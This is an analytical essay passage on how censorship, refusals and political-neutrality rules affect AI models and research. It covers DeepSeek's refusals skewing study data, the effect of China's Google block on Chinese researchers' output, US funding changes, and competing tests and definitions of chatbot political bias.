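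A careful researcher can limit the damage by reporting the refusals. In the example, anywhere from none to all of the 170 refused posts might urge people to organise, so the true share is between 3 and 20 percent. That range is too wide to be much use, but reporting it would keep the researcher from publishing 3.6 percent as a fact. The researcher could settle the question by reading the refused posts, which would take a day or two, or by using a different model, perhaps even another Chinese one, since three of the four in the experiment refused nothing.

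The same problem occurred in *Echoes of Power* (2025), a study that had ChatGPT and DeepSeek rate the expected divergence on a series of geopolitical questions. ChatGPT predicted strong or extreme divergence on 30 questions and DeepSeek on 25. But DeepSeek would not rate 12 of the questions, including whether Taiwan belongs to China and whether China is a democracy, and the study recorded these ratings as missing. ChatGPT predicted high divergence on most of the 12. Someone comparing only the totals could think that DeepSeek generally predicts less disagreement, when it had skipped many of the most disputed questions.

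### Errors that leave no gap in the data

Missing labels are easy to count, but a scholar who asks a model to summarise sources may not notice an omission, because a summary can leave out the main point and still look complete.

*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a test of DeepSeek on 646 politically sensitive topics. The model returned an error or an empty answer for only 12. The researchers compared its final answers with the reasoning it had written beforehand. The two matched closely on science and historical issues but much less on Covid-19, social rights and environmental protests. The final answers tended to drop words related to facts, transparency and governance.

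An answer always leaves out some of the reasoning behind it, so an omission alone is not proof of censorship. The variation between topics is better evidence, because ordinary shortening should not affect answers about environmental protests so much more than answers about science. A scholar who used such a model to summarise a thousand documents on pollution could end up with a systematically milder account of the protests.

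Researchers also use models to simulate surveys. They describe a person's age, income, education and politics to a model, ask it a survey question, and compare its answer with the real person's. *Is DeepSeek a New Voice Among LLMs in Public Opinion Simulation?* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models using about 2,500 American and 2,000 Chinese survey respondents.

DeepSeek-R1 failed to give a valid answer 57 percent of the time on average, and 99.6 percent of the time in the worst case. Qi and colleagues left it out of their main comparison. They suspect censorship on questions about China, but also blame the model's long reasoning, which often used up the space allowed for its response. R1 was much less accurate on the American questions too, including those on gun control and abortion, so censorship can't be the whole explanation.

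The other Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5, did about as well as GPT-4o and Llama on most questions. All the models had trouble representing differences within a group. When asked whether rich people deserve better medical care, Qwen2.5 matched low-income Chinese respondents 55 percent of the time, far more often than the other models, but it did so by giving the same answer for almost every low-income person. This failure to capture variation is a serious weakness of simulated surveys, whether or not a government has censored the model.

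Models can also mislabel political texts without any state rule. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) compares models' labels with human ones on a set of tweets about abortion. Humans labelled 67.5 percent of the tweets as opposing abortion. Qwen, a Chinese model, and Mistral, a French one, each labelled 43.9 percent that way, and Zephyr labelled 27.9 percent. All three labelled many of the tweets opposing abortion as neutral.

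Qwen and Mistral made the same error, so Chinese regulation is an unlikely cause. An error of almost 24 points on an uncensored subject is also a reason not to blame censorship for every mistake a Chinese model makes about politics. A neutrality rule could make this mistake more common if developers responded by training models to avoid calling any opinion strong, but nobody appears to have tested this.

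Scholars can protect themselves with fairly little work by checking a sample of the model's labels by hand, separately for each topic. Labels that are 95 percent accurate on average can still be unreliable for a study if nearly all the errors concern its topic.

### What happened when Chinese researchers lost Google

The best measurements of how restricting information affects researchers predate chatbots. In January 2010, Google announced that it would stop censoring its Chinese search results. After a dispute with the government, its search engine became very hard to use from mainland China at the end of June. Shortly before Google left, the journal *Nature* surveyed almost 800 Chinese scientists, and more than 80 percent said they used Google's search engine to find academic papers.

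Hussinger and Palladini (2024), in *Information Accessibility and Knowledge Creation*, compared how research output changed after 2010 for 1,141 economists in mainland China and 1,004 in Hong Kong and Taiwan, who kept access to Google. The mainland economists' publications fell by about 28 percent relative to the others', and citations to their work by about 30 percent, after adjusting for the number of co-authors. Few economists publish much in a given year, so the 28 percent amounts to about 0.08 of a paper per person per year.

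Economists with foreign co-authors lost less, 20 percent of their publications and 22 percent of their citations. This supports the idea that losing access to information caused the decline, because a colleague abroad could pass on what a search engine no longer found. The quarter of economists whose earlier work had the most citations per paper lost the most, almost 40 percent of their publications.

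The size of the effect is open to doubt. Output fell in the first year, although economics journals often take more than a year to accept a paper. Hussinger and Palladini think the loss of Google delayed authors who were revising papers for less selective journals, which decide faster. They found no effect among authors in the top journals, but that group was small and everyone in it had foreign co-authors. The effect also faded over time.

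The study covers only English-language journals, so an economist who switched to publishing in Chinese would seem to have become less productive. Hong Kong and Taiwan also differ from the mainland in many ways besides access to Google. Hussinger and Palladini themselves call them a "second best" comparison group.

Some Google services remained available until 2014, so other researchers treat that year's complete block as the real loss. Zheng and Wang (2020), in *Shadow of the Great Firewall*, compared inventors in China with inventors of similar technologies in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore. After the block, the inventors in China drew on ideas closer to what they already knew, and their American patents became less valuable. An inventor can file as many patents as before without noticing that they have become less original.

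Sun also studied what happened after China blocked many foreign websites at once in 2014. Citations to Chinese papers fell by about 10 percent more in disciplines that rely heavily on earlier literature than in others. Compared with American papers in the same disciplines, citations to Chinese papers fell by about 22 percent. China was nevertheless catching up with the United States in overall research quality, and this rapid progress hid the loss. Progress at China's AI companies could be hiding a similar loss.

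In all three studies, Chinese researchers did worse after losing access, although the studies used different people, dates and measures. That agreement is more convincing than any single percentage. The government was not trying to restrict most of what these researchers lost. According to Lantern, Chinese regulators considered Google Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, to be legal. The block affected it only because it shared the google.com address.

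China's block on ChatGPT and other foreign chatbots is the closest AI equivalent, since it removes a whole tool. Rules that restrict a few political answers in a domestic chatbot would probably do much less harm to an economist or an engineer. Chinese researchers also have much better substitutes now. In 2010 their main alternative was Baidu, which favoured pages in Chinese over foreign ones, whereas today's Chinese models are close to the best in the world. But researchers rely on AI for more of their work than they ever relied on a search engine for. No study appears to have measured how the block on foreign chatbots has affected Chinese research.

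### What the US government will support

American rules affect research mainly through which subjects federal agencies choose to define, measure and fund. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its AI risk framework. The framework, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), guides organisations in identifying, measuring and reducing the risks of their AI systems. It recommends prioritising workforce diversity and inclusion when managing those risks.

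The administration's main reason is free speech. The Action Plan calls for AI that protects free expression and reflects the truth instead of "social engineering agendas". Trump had already argued in a January 2025 order on censorship that the Biden administration used the fight against misinformation as an excuse to press social networks to suppress lawful opinions. On this view, an official guide that treats misinformation as a risk encourages developers to suppress opinions too. The White House gave no separate reason for removing climate change from the framework, though the plan elsewhere rejects "radical climate dogma" as an obstacle to building data centres and power plants.

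The argument about misinformation has some force, because officials who define the term can count their critics' opinions as misinformation. It is weaker as a reason to remove the term completely, because a model that invents a court case or gives the wrong date for an election is spreading false information whatever anyone thinks of content moderation, and researchers need an agreed way to measure that. The argument doesn't apply to climate change where the risk is the electricity that AI uses.

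NIST had not finished the revision by August 2026, when its website still carried the 2023 text with a notice that a new version was in progress. The framework is voluntary, as OECD's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes, so no university has to stop studying a subject because NIST deletes it. But companies often use the framework to decide what to test, and they may pay for less research on a risk it no longer mentions.

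In March 2025, according to the magazine Wired, NIST sent a new research agreement to the outside scientists working with its AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it wanted from the scientists, and it asked them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". The agreement also no longer included work on tracing where content comes from and labelling AI-generated material.

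Grants matter more to most academics. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation, a major federal funder of basic research, began cancelling grants that no longer matched its priorities, including grants on DEI and misinformation. The agency said it would not support research on combating misinformation that could be used to infringe Americans' freedom of speech. A researcher who loses a grant may still study the subject with private money, but a doctoral student who depended on the grant may have to choose another subject.

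Every government decides which research to pay for, and a new administration may reasonably prefer different subjects. Funding decisions are far milder than the Soviet ban on genetics, because American scientists can still publish and teach what they like. Knowledge is at greater risk when officials choose subjects to avoid findings they would dislike. If research on discrimination by AI systems loses funding while research on "ideological bias" gains it, scientists may become much better at finding one kind of error than the other.

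It is too early to say whether this has happened. No study appears to have compared publications on AI fairness or misinformation before and after these changes. That comparison would be difficult because papers published in 2026 often come from grants awarded years earlier, and many other federal research budgets changed at the same time. Some federal work on false political content has continued. Two months after the Action Plan directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, NIST published a count of the inaccurate and misleading Chinese government narratives in DeepSeek's answers.

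## Whether neutrality can be defined and tested

Supporters of the American neutrality rule say it guards against doctrine by discouraging developers from building their own politics into a tool the government uses. Because some official has to decide what counts as neutral, critics see the rule itself as a doctrine. Who is right depends on whether people with opposing politics could accept the same definition of neutrality, and whether a test of it gives similar results when someone else runs it.

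### Four meanings of neutrality

*Equal treatment* means a model responds equally well to mirrored requests. If it writes a strong essay for gun control, it should write an equally strong one against it. *Coverage* means presenting all the main views on a question. *Abstention* means declining to judge which view is right. *Following the evidence* means reporting what the evidence supports, even when that helps one political party.

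These can require different answers, as a factual question and a moral question show:

| Meaning | "Have humans caused most of the warming since 1950?" | "Should the state execute murderers?" |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | Equally good help for people arguing either side | Equally good help for people arguing either side |
| Coverage | The scientific account and the doubters' account | The main arguments for and against |
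| Abstention | A description of the dispute, with no verdict | A description of the dispute, with no verdict |
| Following the evidence | Yes | What is known about deterrence and wrongful convictions, with no verdict |

On the death penalty, a model can satisfy all four definitions of neutrality at once, because evidence can show how often courts convict innocent people but not how many wrongful convictions a just society should accept. A model can't satisfy all four on climate change, because following the evidence requires it to say that climate change is real, and abstaining rules that out.

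Equal treatment is a standard for comparing two answers, so it doesn't determine what either one should be. A model that refuses to discuss politics meets this standard, and so does one that writes equally weak essays for both sides.

### Both questions under the October clause

An official who asks a government chatbot the climate question wants a fact. GSA's October 2026 clause requires reasonable efforts at accuracy and scientific inquiry, so a plain yes complies. The clause also requires the model to acknowledge uncertainty, so the answer could add that scientists are less sure how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide will cause. An answer that gave doubters equal space would cover both views but would arguably fall short of the clause.

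The official asked about the cause of the warming, so the answer should also pass a test for "unsolicited ideological content". If the model went on to recommend a carbon tax, a tester could fairly object.

The clause gives much less guidance on the death penalty. The question isn't factual, so the duty to be accurate covers only parts of a good answer, such as whether executions deter murder. GSA's June draft, as quoted in Venable (2026), would have required a "neutral, nonpartisan tool", but the agency cut most of that language. A model that answered "no" would not clearly break the clause, and its vendor could say that the official had asked for an opinion. A tester might still call the answer ideological, and the agency can suspend the model at any time. Trump's order, which agencies still have to follow, also calls for nonpartisan tools. A cautious vendor will probably train its model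 to set out both sides and stop there.

That habit suits the death penalty but not climate change, so the vendor has to teach the model to distinguish questions of value from questions of fact. Many questions involve both. Whether to raise tariffs, for example, depends on how tariffs affect prices, which economists can study, and on how much more shoppers should pay to protect factory jobs, which is a value judgment.

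Vendors also need some way to measure bias because, according to Will, the clause gives a contractor seven days to tell the government about any change that materially increases bias in a model's outputs.

### The developers' own tests

In October 2025 OpenAI published an evaluation of ChatGPT with about 500 questions on 100 topics, which it drew from the platforms of the main American parties and from cultural disputes. Each topic has five questions, ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral wording to charged conservative wording. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) lists five faults that count as bias:

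- dismissing the user's viewpoint;
- amplifying the user's political slant;
- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
- covering one side where several legitimate views exist;
- refusing a political question without good reason.

One of OpenAI's own models, GPT-5 thinking, graded each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1. Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than their predecessors. All the models showed little bias on neutral questions and more on charged ones, especially charged liberal questions.

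OpenAI decided what counted as balanced. It based the grading on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and wrote reference answers to illustrate the standard, though even these did not score zero for bias. Whether an answer counts as one-sided also depends on which views OpenAI considers "legitimate", and that is often what people are arguing about.

OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If 1 response in 100 is political, 0.01 percent of all responses is 1 percent of the political ones. If 1 in 1,000 is political, it is 10 percent.

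Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), published a month later, describes a more direct test of equal treatment. The test uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, such as one request to argue for the Democrats' healthcare policy and another to argue for the Republicans'. A pair counts as even-handed if the two answers are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.

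In Anthropic's test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, xAI's Grok 4 scored 96 percent, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 scored 95 and 94 percent. GPT-5 scored 89 percent and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66 percent. Anthropic wrote the criteria and used Sonnet 4.5 as the grader. It also tested Claude with a system prompt that called for balance, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without one.

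Anthropic checked the grading by having other models repeat part of it. GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet 4.5 on 92 percent of even-handedness judgements, while human raters in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85 percent of the time. This shows that the models apply the criteria consistently, but not that the criteria are right. The graders also interpreted the criteria differently in some cases. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

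In the same test, equal treatment and coverage of opposing views did not always go together. Sonnet 4.5 was even-handed 94 percent of the time but acknowledged opposing views in only 35 percent of its answers. Opus 4.1 acknowledged them most often, at 46 percent. Gemini scored highest for even-handedness and Llama 4 lowest, but Llama 4 acknowledged opposing views more often than Gemini. A government that wanted to buy the most neutral model would first have to choose which measure to use.

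### The Washington Post's test

Most chatbots looked much more partisan in the best-known independent test. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, put about 30 political questions from researchers at Stanford and Dartmouth to six models for the Washington Post. Schaul told each model to answer in no more than 30 words, then marked by hand whether the answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning position or both. Answers with both counted as balanced.

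The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments:

| Model | Only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab Arya | 50% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| xAI Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Google Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Arya comes from Gab, a right-wing social network that advertises the model's "conservative principles", so a model can lean left without having a left-wing developer. With about 30 questions, each answer is worth more than 3 percentage points, and the gap between Claude and Grok is a single answer. Schaul asked each question five times and found the results fairly stable. OpenAI and Google both said they couldn't reproduce the one-sided answers.

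*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains why a company might get different results. Its author repeated the experiment on two of the models and removed Schaul's restrictions one at a time. Using the original instructions gave similar results to Schaul's, but the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments then fell sharply:

| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
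|---|---|---|
| Schaul's published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No system prompt at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No system prompt and no fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

Thirty words leave little room for two sides of an argument. Schaul's system prompt also told the models not to give "the essay" a title. The author suspects that the word "essay" encouraged the models to argue for one side, though that effect was within the margin of error.

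The last row depends on another judgement about what counts as balanced. The author kept a question only if at least 30 percent of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30 percent of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. This rule apparently removed 11 of the 30 questions, including one on whether the United States should conquer new territory for its resources. Few Republicans want that, so a model that argues against it isn't opposing the American right.

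But an answer can mention both sides and still favour one. A reader of the post pointed out that Schaul's method would rate a model as neutral even if it always chose the left-wing policy after giving both sides' arguments. The post's author had two newer models rescore the answers for any such preference. About 73 percent of GPT-5.5's answers showed at least some preference for the left, compared with about 30 percent of Claude's. Most of the leaning was mild, and only 10.5 percent of GPT-5.5's answers were solidly left-wing overall.

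GPT-5.5's rate of bias on the same answers was 16 percent if bias meant leaving out the right's arguments and 73 percent if it meant preferring the left's. If an agency set a limit of 20 percent, the model would pass under the first definition and fail under the second.

The ranking of models can reverse when a test measures a different behaviour. Vetto ran simulated conversations about elections in which users kept pressing the model, and assessed whether it held its position and refused to endorse anyone. Grok 4.3 passed 72 percent of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most balanced model in Schaul's test, came last with 30 percent.

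### Why neutrality can only be approximate

Some disagreement between tests would remain even if everyone measured carefully. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that no model can be completely neutral, because the middle of the political spectrum is also a position and silence tends to help whichever side is already stronger. No one can fully check whether a model is neutral either. Judging by consequences requires knowing how each answer will affect politics, and judging by intent requires knowing what the developer wanted. The second problem applies to Trump's order, which forbids developers to encode partisan judgements *intentionally*.

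The political center also differs between countries. According to the LessWrong post, companies offer much the same model in Houston and London, and conservatives in most English-speaking countries accept publicly funded healthcare. An answer that sounds moderate in London may sound left-wing in Houston.

Training data is also a technical obstacle to neutrality. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues classified samples from six public sets of training text as left-leaning, right-leaning or neither. They report between 1.66 and 6.29 times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones. Across eight policy issues, the opinions in the data also closely matched those of the models trained on it (a correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match). Eight issues are few, and a correlation doesn't prove that the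 data caused the models' opinions, but a model could plausibly acquire an unintended lean this way.

A developer could try to correct this by training on equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning documents. In the main pre-training set for OLMo 3, an open model, the sample contained 18,196 left-leaning documents and 10,260 right-leaning ones. To make the numbers match, the developer would have to discard 44 percent of the left-leaning documents, along with whatever facts they contained. That would itself be a political intervention. The labels are also debatable. Ceron and colleagues point out that a slight change can turn a neutral description of a country's tax system into an argument about its inefficiency. When GSA was drafting its clause, the trade association ACT (2026) asked it not to "sweep in ordinary, good-faith training-data decisions" of this kind.

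Fisher and colleagues conclude that developers should aim for partial neutrality. They borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality is a matter of degree, and describe eight ways to approximate it. Some, such as refusing, avoiding the question or presenting every reasonable view, apply to a single answer. Others apply to a whole model, or to all the models people can choose from.

The eight approximations can conflict. *Uniform neutrality* means giving everyone the same answer, which Fisher and colleagues write as

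*M*(*x* | *K*) ≈ *M*(*x* | *L*)

Here *M* is the model, *x* is the question, and *K* and *L* are different facts about the user, such as living in a liberal or a conservative state. *Reflective neutrality* means that the model adopts each user's outlook, so that it favours no group overall. If a liberal and a conservative both ask whether to raise the minimum wage, uniform neutrality requires the model to give them the same answer, while reflective neutrality requires different answers. Both avoid imposing the developer's opinion, but reflective neutrality may leave people hearing only what they already believe.

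The argument that perfect neutrality is impossible is a decisive objection to a rule that requires it, but it doesn't show that all models are equally biased. A model that helps speechwriters from both parties is more neutral than one that helps only Democrats, even if neither is perfectly neutral.

### False balance

Presenting every view can mislead people when one side is wrong. Fisher and colleagues use the term "both-sidesism" for giving a weak claim the same space as a strong one, which suggests that they are equally credible. They turned articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into 48 questions that they thought a model should answer directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several sides on 69 percent of them, which may be an example of both-sidesism. But Fisher and colleagues chose the desired responses themselves, and someone who thinks human rights are open to debate could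 call Claude's answers properly neutral.

Models also scored better for the same habit in Schaul's test. When asked whether the United States should conquer territory for resources, only Gemini offered an argument in favour, that expansion could strengthen the economy. This helped make Gemini the most balanced model in the test. The Decoder objects that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights, so a model could only include them by treating facts or basic rights as matters of opinion.

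A rule that defines balance by the parties' positions also lets politicians change which factual statements count as balanced. Suppose both parties accept that a vaccine is safe, and a chatbot says so. If one party's leaders then start calling the vaccine dangerous, the chatbot's answer counts as one-sided, even though there is no new evidence about the vaccine. The LessWrong post gives a milder example, tariffs. Before Trump, most Republicans cited the evidence that tariffs tend to be harmful, so a model that cites it now has not moved left.

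Defenders of balance can point out that experts are sometimes wrong, and that officials and companies have mislabelled legitimate opinions as misinformation. This is a good reason for a model to mention serious dissent, but not to devote half the answer to it. A model can report that most researchers hold one view, explain why a minority disagrees, and indicate how strong the evidence is. People can then discover a mistake in the consensus without being misled about what the consensus is.

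Andrew Hall, one of the Stanford researchers behind the Post's questions, told Schaul that for most political questions you have to take the facts and "add your values on top of them". A sensible standard would therefore have a model follow the evidence on the facts and present the main views on the values. GSA's clause already covers the first part fairly well. People will still disagree about which parts of a question are factual, but officials would have much less to decide than under a general test for ideology.

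### What a rough test can catch

These tests can be useful despite their faults, though critics of neutrality rules sometimes conclude too quickly that they are not. Large differences between models often remain when the method changes. GPT-5.5 was more one-sided than Claude in every version of the Post's experiment, although the size of the gap varied widely. Llama 4 scored 66 percent in Anthropic's test, far below the other models, and small changes in the criteria would be unlikely to explain that difference.

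A large slant takes far fewer tests to detect than a small one. If a model refuses half of all requests to write a conservative speech and none of the matching liberal requests, the chance that a test of 20 pairs shows no refusals is 0.5 to the 20th power, or about one in a million. If it instead refuses 8 percent of conservative requests and 5 percent of liberal ones, an agency would need roughly 1,050 requests on each side to have an 80 percent chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

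Agencies can therefore use these tests to reject extreme cases, but shouldn't use them to choose between a model that scores 94 percent and one that scores 96. Mirrored requests are the best basis for such a test because officials don't have to decide which side is right. They still have to choose the pairs, and a bad choice brings back false balance. For example, a model shouldn't give the same help with a request to explain why vaccines cause autism as with a request to explain why they don't.

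The public could also do some of the judging. In the Stanford and Dartmouth study, a national sample of 10,000 Americans rated how slanted chatbots' answers were. Hall told Schaul that people preferred neutral answers even to answers that matched their own party. Harrison (2025) reports that, in the same study, a small change to the prompt could make many models more neutral, and that more users trusted the result.

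Developers could therefore respond to such ratings without retraining their models. But ratings measure how fair an answer sounds, and a fair-sounding answer can still be false.

### Disclosure instead of a verdict

A government can avoid most of these judgements by requiring vendors to disclose how their models lean instead of deciding how they should. Officials would only have to check that vendors had published the required information and that it was true. Buyers could reach their own conclusions, and two agencies with different needs could reasonably choose different models.

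Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label" for AI models. It would report a model's political lean separately on matters such as economic and social policy, and describe possible sources of bias, including the training data and the people who rated the model's answers. Each country and language might need its own label. Fisher and colleagues leave open whether governments, companies or users should decide what the labels include. A poorly designed label would do less harm than a poorly chosen pass mark for neutrality, because a misleading label doesn't force a developer to change its model.

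Disclosure has limits. An earlier experiment with biased chatbots suggested that a slant can influence even people who know about it. A company may also leave out the instructions that matter most. Few citizens would read a label on an agency's chatbot, so disclosure mainly helps professional buyers, journalists and researchers.

Governments should disclose their own tests too. Schaul published his prompt and code, which let a critic show how much the 30-word limit had affected the results. Anthropic released its questions and grading instructions for similar scrutiny. If GSA keeps its questions and methods secret, outsiders can't find similar flaws, and a vendor may change an accurate model to satisfy a bad test. The agency could keep vendors from training their models on the questions by publishing its grading criteria in advance, releasing the questions only after each round, and writing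 new ones for the next.

Publishing the tests would also help to settle whether the American rule protects officials from a vendor's politics or imposes the government's. If the tests compared answers to mirrored requests and checked facts, they would protect officials without imposing a view. But however the clause described the rule, it would impose the government's politics if the tests marked a model down for mentioning systemic racism or climate change in an accurate answer.
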